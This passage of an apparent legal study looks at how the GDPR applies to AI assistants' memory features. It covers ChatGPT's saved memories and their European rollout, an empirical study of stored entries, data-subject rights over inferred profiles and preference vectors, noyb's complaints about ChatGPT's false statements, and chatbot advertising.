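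OpenAI tested how well the new design recalled useful facts, followed preferences and kept up with the passage of time. To test whether it followed preferences, OpenAI checked whether ChatGPT offered vegetarian dishes to someone who had said she was vegetarian. OpenAI does not describe any test of how often ChatGPT wrongly attributes a preference to someone.

ChatGPT can keep acting on an outdated preference, at least according to one user's blog post, *The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3* (2026). The user had once discussed an experiment with a plant-based diet. Two weeks later the user was eating normally again, but ChatGPT was still recommending vegan restaurants. This is a single anecdote, and OpenAI undertook the redesign partly to reduce such errors.

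Dreaming fits the GDPR's definition of profiling more closely than the original list did, because it processes months of chats to infer a user's preferences and goals.

### How each version reached Europe

OpenAI has released most of these features later in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) than elsewhere. Custom instructions, an older feature that lets users write notes for ChatGPT to follow, also arrived there later.

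| Feature | First wide release | Release in the European Economic Area |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | 20 July 2023, paying users | 21 August 2023 (EU) |
| Saved memories | 29 April 2024, paying users | Around 5 September 2024 |
| Past chats, paying users | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025, off by default |
| Past chats, free users | 3 June 2025 | 3 June 2025, opt-in |
| June 2026 design | 4 June 2026, paying users in the US | No announcement by 30 October 2026 |

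Most of these dates come from OpenAI's release notes and announcements. The date for saved memories comes from TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new software features. It reported that the European release took about two weeks. LatestLY reproduces OpenAI's 9 May 2025 post confirming that all paying users in the region had the past-chats feature.

The defaults also differed in Europe. In most of the world, OpenAI switched on the use of past chats for everyone who already had memory enabled, but paying users in Europe had to turn it on themselves in the settings. Free users there saw a prompt first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users*.

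OpenAI has said very little about why it left Europe out. In April 2025, it said that additional regulatory reviews were necessary, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*, a news report. It did not specify which law it meant or who was conducting the reviews, so they could have been an internal risk assessment, talks with an authority, or both. The April 2024 release note gave no reason for the earlier exclusion, which also covered South Korea, so the GDPR can't be the whole explanation.

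Users guessed at the reason for the delay. One post on OpenAI's forum, *So OpenAI's solution to the EU's privacy laws is... to lock us out entirely?*, argued that the company could not or would not offer real consent and deletion, and that it was afraid of European regulators. It ended with a link to news of an Italian fine against OpenAI. The later release gives this guess some support, because the main difference in the European version was that users had to opt in. But OpenAI has not said that consent was the obstacle, and the delay lasted only four weeks.

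*The Compliance Trap* goes further, arguing that memory which runs automatically in the background cannot comply with the GDPR and that this is why the June 2026 design is missing from Europe. Its premise that such memory is profiling is probably right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the GDPR allows profiling that has a legal basis and respects the user's rights. OpenAI had also released the first version of dreaming in Europe a year earlier, as an opt-in feature. That release does not prove the feature lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law keeps all automatic memory out.

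It is unclear whether OpenAI held the 2026 design back because of European law. The first release was limited to the US, and OpenAI promised "additional countries" within weeks without naming any. It usually names Europe when it excludes it. For example, on 13 August 2026 it announced that Computer History, a feature that records activity on a Mac, was unavailable in Europe, and a week later it released the feature there, switched off by default. The release notes list neither a European exclusion nor a European launch for the new memory.

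### The legal basis for memory

OpenAI's announcements and help page on memory do not name a legal basis under the GDPR. Its European privacy policy that took effect in February 2024 set out legal bases by broad purpose: the contract with the user for providing the service, and legitimate interests for improving it and training models. If memory is part of the service, the contract would be its legal basis.

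That basis is open to challenge. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. It doubted that personalised content was indispensable to a social network that could offer an equivalent service without it. ChatGPT can answer questions with memory switched off, so memory does not seem indispensable either.

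OpenAI could reply that memory is a service in its own right, and that nobody can provide it without storing something. This argument is fairly convincing when a user types "remember that I don't eat meat" or has turned on the use of past chats. It is weaker when ChatGPT saves an entry without being asked, because the user may not know that she has requested the service.

The choice of legal basis also affects what Marta can demand. She has a right to portability only if the processing is based on consent or a contract, and a right to object if it is based on legitimate interests.

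OpenAI would most likely also need explicit consent for Marta's political opinions and beliefs. Turning on "Reference chat history" is a deliberate act, but explicit consent has to cover a specified use of these data. Whether the switch covers "Votes on environmental grounds" would depend on what the screen showed her before she pressed it. A general promise of more relevant answers would probably not be enough.

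### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

OpenAI's pages describe how ChatGPT's memory is designed but not what it stores about people in practice. The best outside evidence on that is a February 2026 study by Dash and colleagues. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. To qualify, people needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. Twenty-seven participants lived in the US and 48 in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

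The researchers searched the donated data for the trace that the "bio" tool leaves in a conversation when it updates the list, then identified the user message that had prompted each update. They found no entries for 15 participants. The study analysed 2,050 entries from the other 65, an average of about 32 each. These entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so in those conversations ChatGPT saved something after roughly one message in eleven.

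The search for memory-update requests found matches from only 25 of the 65 participants. However, the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are English, and 30 participants wrote mainly in other languages. If the search had no translations, it would have missed a request containing the Italian word "ricorda". It could also have counted messages that were not requests, since a word like "save" also appears in questions about money. If all 84 requests came from English speakers, and those speakers accounted for half the entries, about 8% of their entries would have been requested, and ChatGPT would still have created more than nine in ten without being asked.

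Saving details without a request does not in itself contradict what OpenAI had told users, since the 2024 announcement said ChatGPT would pick up details by itself. In a screenshot in the paper, a user's statement that they preferred work-life balance was enough for ChatGPT to save "User prefers work-life balance" without being asked.

That entry is a small statement of values, and the study gives some idea of how common such statements are. The researchers sorted entries by the kinds of mental state they mention. Of the 52% with psychological content, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Intentions appeared in 16%, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%, and some entries fell into several categories. "Belief" covered a person's values, self-image and picture of the world, so it is the closest category to a model of values. About 117 entries, or 6% of the total,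 recorded a belief. Not all of them concern values in the ordinary sense. The paper's example is a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach and money is short.

Desires, intentions and beliefs tend to last longer than emotions, so they are more useful to an assistant that talks to the same person over months. They also reveal more about who that person is. Dash and colleagues think ChatGPT favours such lasting information, in line with OpenAI's stated aim of not storing short-lived details.

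These psychological labels are fairly reliable. Two of the authors labelled a sample by hand, and they agreed with each other 96% of the time and with the language model that had labelled the full set 93% of the time. The legal labels are less reliable. On 100 English entries, the two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time.

### How closely the entries follow what users said

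Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said, but the paper defines this figure as the average share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history. Common words will appear in any long history. The share is 47% when the comparison uses only the message that prompted the entry, and 63% when it also includes earlier messages in the same conversation. The history used for the 84% figure also includes earlier memory entries, so some of the matching words may be ChatGPT's own.

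In a second, more informative test, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries by hand and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

On these figures, almost a quarter of the entries went beyond what the user had said. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend. ChatGPT could similarly record Marta as a vegetarian after she asks for a vegetarian menu for her guests. Some of the entries rated as unsupported may be accurate, because users had uploaded files that the judging model did not have access to.

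The researchers also built a tool that rewrites questions before the user sends them. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. They tested it on about 36 messages that had led to memories, and GPT-4o rated almost all the rewritten versions as revealing less about the user. Human annotators found the answers stayed about as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. However, the tool leaves users to protect their own privacy, and they would have to choose between using it and getting a personalised answer.

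### Why 28% understates the personal data

The labelling model found personal data in only 28% of entries because of the instructions Dash and colleagues gave it. They listed kinds of information, such as a name, an address, or economic, cultural and social identity. They also told the model to treat general facts that do not identify anyone, such as "language preference", as non-personal.

Under the GDPR, "User likes Nirvana" is personal data because OpenAI stores it in an identifiable person's account. The researchers' participants received these entries by using their right of access. Because that right covers a person's own data, this supports classifying the entries as personal data.

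The 28% is more useful as a rough guide to what would happen if someone else received the entries without the account numbers, as in the Single Resolution Board case. Dash and colleagues found names in 41% of the entries they labelled as personal data, and those entries could identify people even without the account numbers.

### Sensitive entries and OpenAI's rule

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its help page still said ChatGPT was trained this way in January 2026, when Dash and colleagues took a screenshot. They conclude that ChatGPT's memories contain a considerable amount of sensitive information despite this policy.

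OpenAI had never promised to leave out names or occupations, so most of the personal data the researchers found is not evidence against it. The relevant figure is the 7% of entries, about 144, that were labelled as special category data. At least one of these entries appeared in the files of 54% of participants, and 61% of the entries involved health.

The whole dataset contained only 84 recognised requests. Even if all 84 had been for sensitive entries, nobody would have asked for about 60 of the sensitive entries. If requests were no more common for sensitive entries than for others, the number of unrequested sensitive entries would be closer to 138.

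These numbers depend on the weaker set of labels. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary entries, about 60 of the 144 would be mistakes. It may also have missed sensitive entries, which would raise the true number. What OpenAI considers sensitive may not match the GDPR's categories, since the 2024 announcement gave only health as an example. Settling how many of the 144 entries broke the rule would require reading them closely, together with the messages they came from.

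Even so, errors are unlikely to explain all of them. The data suggest that OpenAI's training did not reliably keep health and similar details out of memory. It is less clear whether this was a breach, because OpenAI described what it was training ChatGPT to do but did not guarantee the result. The study also can't show how much the training achieved, because it did not count the sensitive remarks that ChatGPT did not save.

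The study also does not cover the newer designs. It found entries through traces that the "bio" tool left in conversations. Dreaming works in the background, so the same method would probably miss what it writes. Combining many chats gives more chances to infer a belief that nobody stated, but no comparable figures exist for such a process.

The legal test is stricter than OpenAI's rule. Article 9 requires an exception for every stored entry that reveals a belief or a health condition, including entries that slip past a filter. By October 2026, OpenAI had replaced the help page's statement about training ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively with a warning that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The warning fits the study's findings better, but it does not amount to explicit consent, and it makes it harder for OpenAI to present sensitive entries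 as accidents.

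## Moving memory between assistants: access, correction, deletion and portability

A user who switches AI assistants can take much of the old assistant's memory with her. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic made its tool for importing memories into Claude available to users on its free plan. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) presents this as an attempt to win customers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Google has a similar tool for Gemini. Since 2018, the GDPR has given people a right to move their data between companies, but that right covers a different set of data from the one these tools transfer.

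### How the tools move a memory

To import memories from another company's assistant into Claude, a user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into that assistant. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* reproduces the prompt, which requests every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, with dates if available and in the user's own words where possible, as well as confirmation that the list is complete. The user pastes the answer into Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries, which she can review.

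The list of memories a user carries to another assistant is text that a language model has written about its own records. If the software puts the user's stored entries into the prompt, the model can copy them out fairly reliably, though it may skip or reword some. It cannot copy entries that the software has left out. The model's confirmation that the list is complete is also generated text, so it proves little. A preference vector or a personal LoRA would not appear in the list, because the model cannot read either.

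Google's tool accepts the same kind of pasted text. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* also describes a second route, in which the user downloads her past chats from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads them to Gemini as a .zip file of up to 5 GB. This transfers the conversations themselves, but Gemini then has to work out from them what she cares about. As of April 2026, Google did not offer either import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so Marta could not have used either in Ghent. Anthropic's help page lists no such exclusion.

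A user who wants to take her memory out of Claude can open the memory panel in the settings, which according to Anthropic shows the memory exactly as Claude sees it. She can also ask Claude to write out its memories word for word, but the panel is safer because it does not depend on the model copying correctly. Either way, she has to copy and paste the text herself.

Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Claude also leaves politics out of its memory by default. Marta's sentences about meat and voting are therefore among the least likely to transfer to Claude, unless she adds them again by hand.

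### What an access request must return

Marta can also ask her provider directly for a copy of her data under Article 15(3). The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) leave little doubt that the copy must include guesses about her. They cover data inferred from other data, such as algorithmic results and the results of "a personalization or recommendation process", which describes a preference vector almost exactly. The provider must hand over the data even if they are wrong or it had no right to process them, and Marta does not have to give a reason.

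In May 2023, the Court of Justice considered what counts as a copy of personal data (case C-487/21). An Austrian credit agency had sent a man a summary of his data, and he wanted the emails and database extracts that contained it. The Court held that he was entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all his data. According to Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, this can include extracts from documents or databases if he needs them to exercise his other rights.

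A list that a chatbot writes on request does not meet that standard, because nobody has checked it against the database. The EDPB accepts download tools, but if a tool leaves data out, the company must supply that data another way. It also accepts a compilation instead of the original documents, as long as the content is unchanged. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short guide for the public, says people should receive "the actual data, not just summaries". OpenAI's answer to an access request would be incomplete if it contained only the high-level summary that ChatGPT displays, which may omit details.

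The right of access can cover memory entries for a while after they are deleted. The EDPB wants companies to tell people about data that survive only in a backup, and to provide the data where technically feasible. The same reasoning should apply to OpenAI's logs of deleted memories.

The closest example to the vector in the guidelines is an online shop that stores its customers' activity as codes. The shop must supply the codes with a document explaining them. Marta's provider would likewise have to send her the three weights and explain that the third, 2.0, raises the score of answers that favour the environment.

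A personal LoRA is harder to hand over in a useful form. The EDPB warns that providing hundreds of pages of log files may satisfy the right of access formally but not in practice, because the reader learns nothing from them. Marta would learn even less from thousands of matrix entries, unless the provider added a few answers written with and without the LoRA. If the LoRA is on her phone and the supplier is a controller, the supplier probably cannot just tell her to look there, since the EDPB considers it inappropriate to refer people to data on their own devices.

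Trade secrets give the provider a limited defence. In one of the EDPB's examples, a medical supply shop measures a customer's legs for compression stockings, and she asks for the measurements so that she can buy cheaper stockings elsewhere. The shop may withhold the measurements only if it proves that they would reveal its secret measuring technique, and it must still provide any that would not. Marta's three numbers reveal hardly anything about the scoring function φ, so her provider would struggle to make this argument.

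Custers and Vrabec were more doubtful in 2024, concluding that the right of access covers inferred data only in part. They gave two main reasons. The Court of Justice had held in *YS* that legal analysis is not personal data, and companies largely decided for themselves how to weigh access against their trade secrets. The first reason does not apply well to a record that describes a person's politics. The second is much weaker since *Dun & Bradstreet*, which gave that decision to authorities and courts. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse some access requests, but it is not yet law.

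### Why portability stops at inferences

Article 20 is narrower because it applies only when the provider relies on consent or a contract, and it covers only data that the person "has provided to a controller".

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), which the EDPB later endorsed, interpret "provided" to cover more than what people type into forms. It also covers data such as a search history or the heartbeat that a fitness band records, because the right would be of little use if companies could keep the data that people generate by using a service. The Guidelines exclude anything the company creates by analysing those data, so a smart meter's readings are portable but a profile of the household based on them is not. They expressly exclude data created by "a personalisation or recommendation process", although the EDPB uses nearly the same words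 for data that people can access.

The exclusion follows fairly naturally from the text, since nobody would normally say that Marta "provided" a conclusion she has never seen. There is also an economic argument. *Data portability in a data-driven world* argues that the added value of inferred data comes from the companies that pay for the analysis. They might invest less in it if they had to give the results to competitors.

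Custers and Vrabec accept that the right to data portability probably does not cover inferred data, but find this concerning. In their view, portability also serves transparency and fairness, and it cannot do that if it leaves out what companies have concluded about people. They point to borderline cases such as Airbnb hosts' reputation scores, which come from guests' reviews. They also report that the European Commission thought the Working Party had already gone too far in favour of individuals.

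The exclusion matters less than it seems for preference vectors. Another provider could do little with w = (−0.5, 1.2, 2.0), because its own scoring function would use different dimensions. The choices behind the vector would be much more useful, because the new provider could fit its own weights to them. Those choices are observed data, so Marta can take them with her. Her current provider could object to including the answers she was choosing between, because its model wrote them. But a record that she picked "A" 22 times would be meaningless without those answers, and the Working Party wants companies to interpret "provided" broadly.

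Text memories are only partly portable. "Avoids meat for ethical reasons" restates something Marta typed, so she can reasonably claim to have provided it, even if the software chose the words. "Votes on environmental grounds" is an inference, so the right to portability does not cover it. Going by the entries that Dash and colleagues examined, perhaps three quarters of a typical ChatGPT memory would count as provided.

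The import tools do not apply this distinction. Marta can paste Anthropic's prompt into a chat to ask the old assistant for everything it has learned, including inferences, and may get more this way than by invoking Article 20. But the old provider has no duty to make the prompt work, and could train its model to decline. The Working Party says that the new provider is also free to refuse her data, and should keep only what is relevant to its service.

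Moving a guess can also change its status. Anthropic's prompt asks for each entry as a date followed by the content, without showing whether the user said it or the software inferred it. Once Marta has pasted "Votes on environmental grounds" into a new assistant, it looks like her own statement. The law may treat it as one, because the Working Party considers data received through portability to be "provided by" the user at the new company. If so, she would have the right to transfer the sentence to a third assistant. The new provider might also argue that she consented to its use by pasting it, but the GDPR requires explicit consent for political opinions, and copying a long list without reading it closely is unlikely to qualify.

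### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, gives users a stronger portability right. Under Article 6(9), a company the Commission has designated a "gatekeeper" must give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data they provided or generated through their activity on the designated service. This right applies whatever the legal basis of the processing. Users can also authorise another company to fetch the data directly.

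The text does not settle whether Marta's vector is "generated through" her activity. One could argue that it is, because the vector would not exist without her choices. I find it more natural to say that her activity generated the choices and the provider's software generated the vector.

Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act may fill very little of the gap unless the Commission designates an assistant, because the Act binds only designated services. The Commission's first list, in September 2023, named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, for services such as search engines, social networks and operating systems. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but the Commission designated none at that time, and Google's duties for its search engine do not automatically extend to Gemini.

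### What makes an inference wrong

Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected. The meaning is obvious for a date of birth, but an inference can be wrong in more than one way. It may have been false from the start, have become outdated, or be a fair reading of the evidence that the person nevertheless rejects.

The leading recent case on correction is *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025). According to the Court of Justice's press release *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female but had a male gender identity. The asylum authority still registered VP as female, and later refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court held that the authority had to correct the entry if it was inaccurate. Inside Privacy's *CJEU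 rules on right of rectification of gender identity* explains that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

The Court assessed accuracy in light of the purpose for which the authority had collected the data. The entry was already wrong when the authority made it, so VP did not have to show that anything had changed.

This helps Marta if the sentence about her vote was false. Suppose she votes mainly on housing and asked about environmental policy to help her niece with a school essay. The sentence is meant to describe how she votes, so it is inaccurate for that purpose even if the inference looked sensible. Her own statement should be enough evidence, because voting is secret and a provider that asked for proof would be collecting more political data to correct what it had. Custers and Vrabec similarly note that a company often cannot check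 what people say about their preferences and may have to take their word for it.

Outdated entries are easier to fix. The GDPR requires companies to keep data up to date where necessary. If Marta starts eating meat again, "avoids meat" becomes false, but "said in May 2025 that she avoided meat" remains true, and an assistant that received the date could tell that the entry might be old.

The third situation is the hardest. Custers and Vrabec imagine a company that infers someone's taste in music with 95% accuracy. The listener says the result is wrong about her, the company says its method is statistically sound, and the GDPR has no rule for deciding who prevails. Some predictions cannot be checked at all. If a company estimates that someone has a 75% risk of developing cancer within five years, neither outcome will show whether the estimate was right. Custers and Vrabec conclude that the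 right to correction, as worded, does not extend to inferred data, and that the right to deletion may be more useful to people.

That seems too pessimistic for memory entries. A provider that stores "Votes on environmental grounds" has recorded a guess about Marta as a fact, and cannot easily defend it as a sound estimate. It could solve the problem by recording what it knows, for example that she has often asked about environmental policy.

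Marta's vector yields statistical predictions, so under the purpose test in *Deldits* its accuracy depends on how well it predicts her choices, which she can test. Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that she will pick a certain answer in each of 20 comparisons, and she picks it in only ten. If the 80% were right, a result that low or lower would occur in about one in 400 such tests, so she would have good evidence that the vector is inaccurate. If she picked it 16 times, the vector would be accurate for its purpose even if she disliked what it implied about her politics.

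Marta cannot rewrite the choices themselves just because she now regrets them. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice said that a candidate may not use the right to correction to improve his answers after the exam, but that his record would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up his script with another candidate's. Marta could therefore have any choices her partner made on her laptop removed.

Article 16 lets people add a statement to incomplete data, but Custers and Vrabec also note that companies usually store such statements in a separate part of their systems that the analysis never uses. This is much less of a problem for assistants with text memories. If the provider adds "Marta says this is wrong" to an entry, the model receives the note along with the entry and can act on it.

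### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb tested the duty of accuracy by complaining that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Christakis, in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, writes that the complaint went to the Austrian authority and that the public figure was presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data.

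The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children and received a 21-year prison sentence, and mixed this with true details about his life. OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate. In the complaint, noyb (2025) argues that this warning effectively admits that the model cannot comply with the duty of accuracy. noyb concedes that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the story.

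Both complaints concern statements that a model generated from its weights, and no single weight stores a date of birth. A memory entry is a line in a database that a provider can change in seconds, so OpenAI's technical defence would not work for it. The defence might work better for a personal LoRA, because one wrong belief about Marta could be spread over thousands of weights. But a provider can retrain or discard one user's LoRA with a small fraction of the compute needed to retrain a general model.

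### What remains after Marta deletes a chat

Custers and Vrabec expect companies to resist deletion requests under Article 17 more strongly when the data are inferences, which companies tend to regard as their own product. That view should not help a provider that relies on explicit consent to store a user's political opinions, because the provider loses its exception under Article 9 when the user withdraws consent.

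A greater difficulty is that the provider stores a chat separately from the conclusions drawn from it. If Marta's assistant works like ChatGPT, the entry about meat will remain when she deletes the chat about recipes. Deleting one chat is arguably not a request to erase everything the software learned from it, so she would do better to ask the provider in writing to delete all data about her diet. A provider could make such deletion easier by linking each entry to the messages behind it.

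A summary may combine many chats. Suppose the sentence about voting rests on four chats and Marta deletes one. To remove that chat's influence, the provider has to rewrite the summary from the remaining chats, and the other three may produce the same sentence. If she deletes only the sentence, it may return the next time the software updates the summary. Custers and Vrabec describe the same problem in local government, where an official deletes a record from the municipality's database and a nightly update from the central database puts it back.

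The provider therefore has to stop the software from making the same inference again. An instruction such as "do not record that Marta votes on environmental grounds" would itself preserve the fact she wanted deleted. A general block on political inferences, like Claude's default setting, avoids this.

### Refitting a vector

Deleting a chat does not change a vector that the software has already fitted. To take a simple case, suppose that Marta made 25 choices between answers that differed only on the environment, by one point. In the first 20 she always picked the greener answer, and in the last five she picked it twice, which makes 22 out of 25. Without a penalty on large weights, the best-fitting weight w makes the predicted share equal to the actual one:

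σ(w) = 22/25, so w = ln(22/3) ≈ 2.0.

She then deletes a chat that contained ten of the early choices. That leaves 12 greener choices out of 15, and refitting the weight gives ln(12/3) ≈ 1.4. With her other weights unchanged, the predicted chance that she prefers answer A about the city's traffic falls from 80% to about 69%. If the provider deletes the chat but keeps the weight at 2.0, the deleted choices still influence the answers she gets.

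Refitting produces exactly the vector that the software would have computed if the ten choices had never existed. For a few weights and a few dozen choices, this takes a fraction of a second, but the provider must still have the other 15 choices. A provider that updates the weights after each choice and then discards the choice usually cannot subtract one chat's influence exactly, and may have to erase the whole vector and start again. Keeping less raw data, which the GDPR generally encourages, makes partial deletion harder here.

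Correction works in a similar way. The provider could overwrite the 2.0 with a lower number, but the next refit on the old choices would restore the 2.0. If Marta's views have changed, the provider can instead give old choices less influence. If each of the first 20 counts as a tenth of a choice, the total is equivalent to four greener choices and three others. The weight then drops to ln(4/3) ≈ 0.3, below the 0.6 at which the traffic answer switches from A to B. Using only the last five choices would give −0.4, but five choices are weak evidence. The GDPR does not say how fast a preference should expire.

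Without such a change, Marta would have to correct the vector by using the assistant, picking the less green answer ten times in a row before her traffic answer switched. That could take months, but Article 16 requires correction without undue delay.

### Marta's four requests

If Marta decides to leave her provider, she should ask for her data before she asks for deletion, because a company cannot provide what it has already erased. Moving the data does not delete it at the old provider, and correcting it there will not change a copy she has pasted elsewhere.

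| Right | Text profile | Vector | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Both sentences, word for word | All three weights, with an explanation | The provider sends only a summary, or numbers she cannot interpret |
| Correction (Article 16) | The provider changes or dates the sentence | The provider removes choices that were not hers, or discounts old ones, and refits | The provider says its estimate is statistically sound |
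| Deletion (Article 17) | The provider deletes the sentence and blocks new political inferences | The provider deletes the choices and refits, or erases the vector | Remaining chats support the same conclusion |
| Portability (Article 20) | Probably the sentence about meat, but not the one about voting | Her choices, but not the weights | The new assistant may refuse the data or be unable to use them |

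### Entries about other people

Marta has also talked about her partner, Jonas. Her file records that he has applied for a job in Oslo, which she mentioned, and that he distrusts environmental parties, which the software inferred from her account of an argument. Both statements are his personal data, and the second reveals a political opinion. They may be her data too, since the EDPB accepts that information can relate to more than one person.

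If Marta asks for a copy of her file, Article 15(4) requires the provider to consider Jonas's rights. It cannot refuse merely because the file mentions him. It must show that disclosure would harm his rights, then black out only the passages concerned and send the rest. Returning the sentence about Oslo can hardly harm him, because Marta supplied it. An inference she has never seen could reveal something Jonas has chosen not to tell her, so the provider has a better reason to withhold it.

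Jonas can make his own access request, but he would probably get little from it. The EDPB expects companies to search records about other people if those records are likely to contain the requester's data. If the file calls him only "partner", the provider cannot find his data until he says whose partner he is. Its answer would then reveal what Marta has said in private conversations, so it would also have to protect her rights.

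When Marta moves her memory, the Working Party would allow the new company to process the data about Jonas only under her control and for her personal purposes. If Jonas also had an account there, the company could not add that data to a profile of him. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. If Google offered the import feature in Europe on those terms, this use would be hard to reconcile with the Working Party's position whenever the chats mention other people.

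The Working Party also recommends tools that let users leave out other people's data. By default, Anthropic's prompt instead lists family among the details to export. According to the help page, users can edit the prompt to exclude sensitive information, so Marta has to make sure herself that Jonas's politics aren't passed to her new assistant.

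## Advertising in chatbots: a profile used for a second purpose

When Marta's assistant suggests a vegetarian recipe, it uses the sentence about meat for the purpose she intended. The provider could also use that sentence to choose which advertisements she sees. Meta and OpenAI have begun to select advertisements based on what people tell their chatbots, with more restrictions in Europe than elsewhere.

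### What Meta and OpenAI do

More than a billion people use Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, each month. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertising. Someone who chats about hiking might then see an advertisement for boots. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch, so the change did not affect Marta.

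According to Swipe Insight's *Meta Uses AI Interactions to Personalize Ads and Content Recommendations*, Meta does not use conversations about religion, politics, health or ethnicity to target advertising. AI chats on WhatsApp influence Meta's other apps only if the user has linked her accounts.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's answers on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it matched advertisements with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, among other things. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the software may also use memories and recent chats to select an advertisement if the user has switched on both memory and ad personalisation. A separate switch keeps past chats and memory out of the selection.

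In August 2026 OpenAI extended the advertising to 31 European countries, as it announced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). It told European users by email that the advertisements would not be personalised at first and would not draw on past chats or memories, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026). Before it personalises them, OpenAI will ask each user to opt in. The version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) dated 24 August already covers both stages:

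| Setting | What the software uses to select advertisements | Legal basis according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, ads viewed, account and device data, and data from advertisers, such as purchases | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day and device type | Legitimate interests |
| Free plan without ads | Nothing, but the user gets fewer messages and loses some tools | None stated |

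OpenAI's August policy is less strict than the plan it outlined in June. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported then that the company would show advertisements only to people who had explicitly opted in. Under the August policy, people who refuse personalisation still see generic advertisements.

OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and it currently accepts no political advertising. However, its help page does not clearly rule out using a memory about someone's health or politics to choose an advertisement that appears under a chat about holidays. Meta's exclusion, as Swipe Insight describes it, applies to the targeting itself.

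### Recipes, iron tablets and a political party

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to process them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. If the person has not consented to the new purpose and no law authorises it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider:

- how closely the two purposes are linked;
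- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a special category;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The Court of Justice looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and thought that correcting errors was linked in this way to serving the customers. Using customer data to sell advertising to another company would be harder to connect with the original service.

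OpenAI's documents show the change of purpose. The previous version of its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, listed Memory under personalising the service, so that ChatGPT could give more consistent responses. OpenAI relied on contract and legitimate interests as its legal bases for that purpose, and the policy did not mention advertising. A memory that ChatGPT saved in May therefore predates the advertising purpose. OpenAI has to tell users about a new purpose before processing their data for it, but this notice does not make the new purpose compatible with the original one.

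Suppose three advertisers want to reach people like Marta. The first sells a vegetarian cookbook, which is close to her original request, and the worst likely consequence is a purchase she regrets. If the provider used only "avoids meat", it could at least argue that the purposes are compatible. But she mentioned meat to get help with dinner, and might not expect the provider to earn money from it.

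The second advertiser sells iron tablets and wants to reach people who may be short of iron because they eat no meat. The entry contains nothing about Marta's health, but the advertising system would use it as a sign of a deficiency. This use brings the entry much closer to health data, and the advertisement might also worry her into buying tablets she doesn't need.

The third is a green party, interested only in the words "for ethical reasons" or the sentence about her vote. The data probably reveal a belief, the new purpose is unrelated to recipes, and the result could be an attempt to influence an election. I can't see how a provider could call this new purpose compatible with the original one.

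A separate EU law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025 and leads to the same answer. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if the controller collected the data from those people and they explicitly consented to that use. The regulation also bans profiling with special category data for this purpose, so the party could not use Marta's voting entry this way even if she consented.

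### Why consent is the likely legal basis

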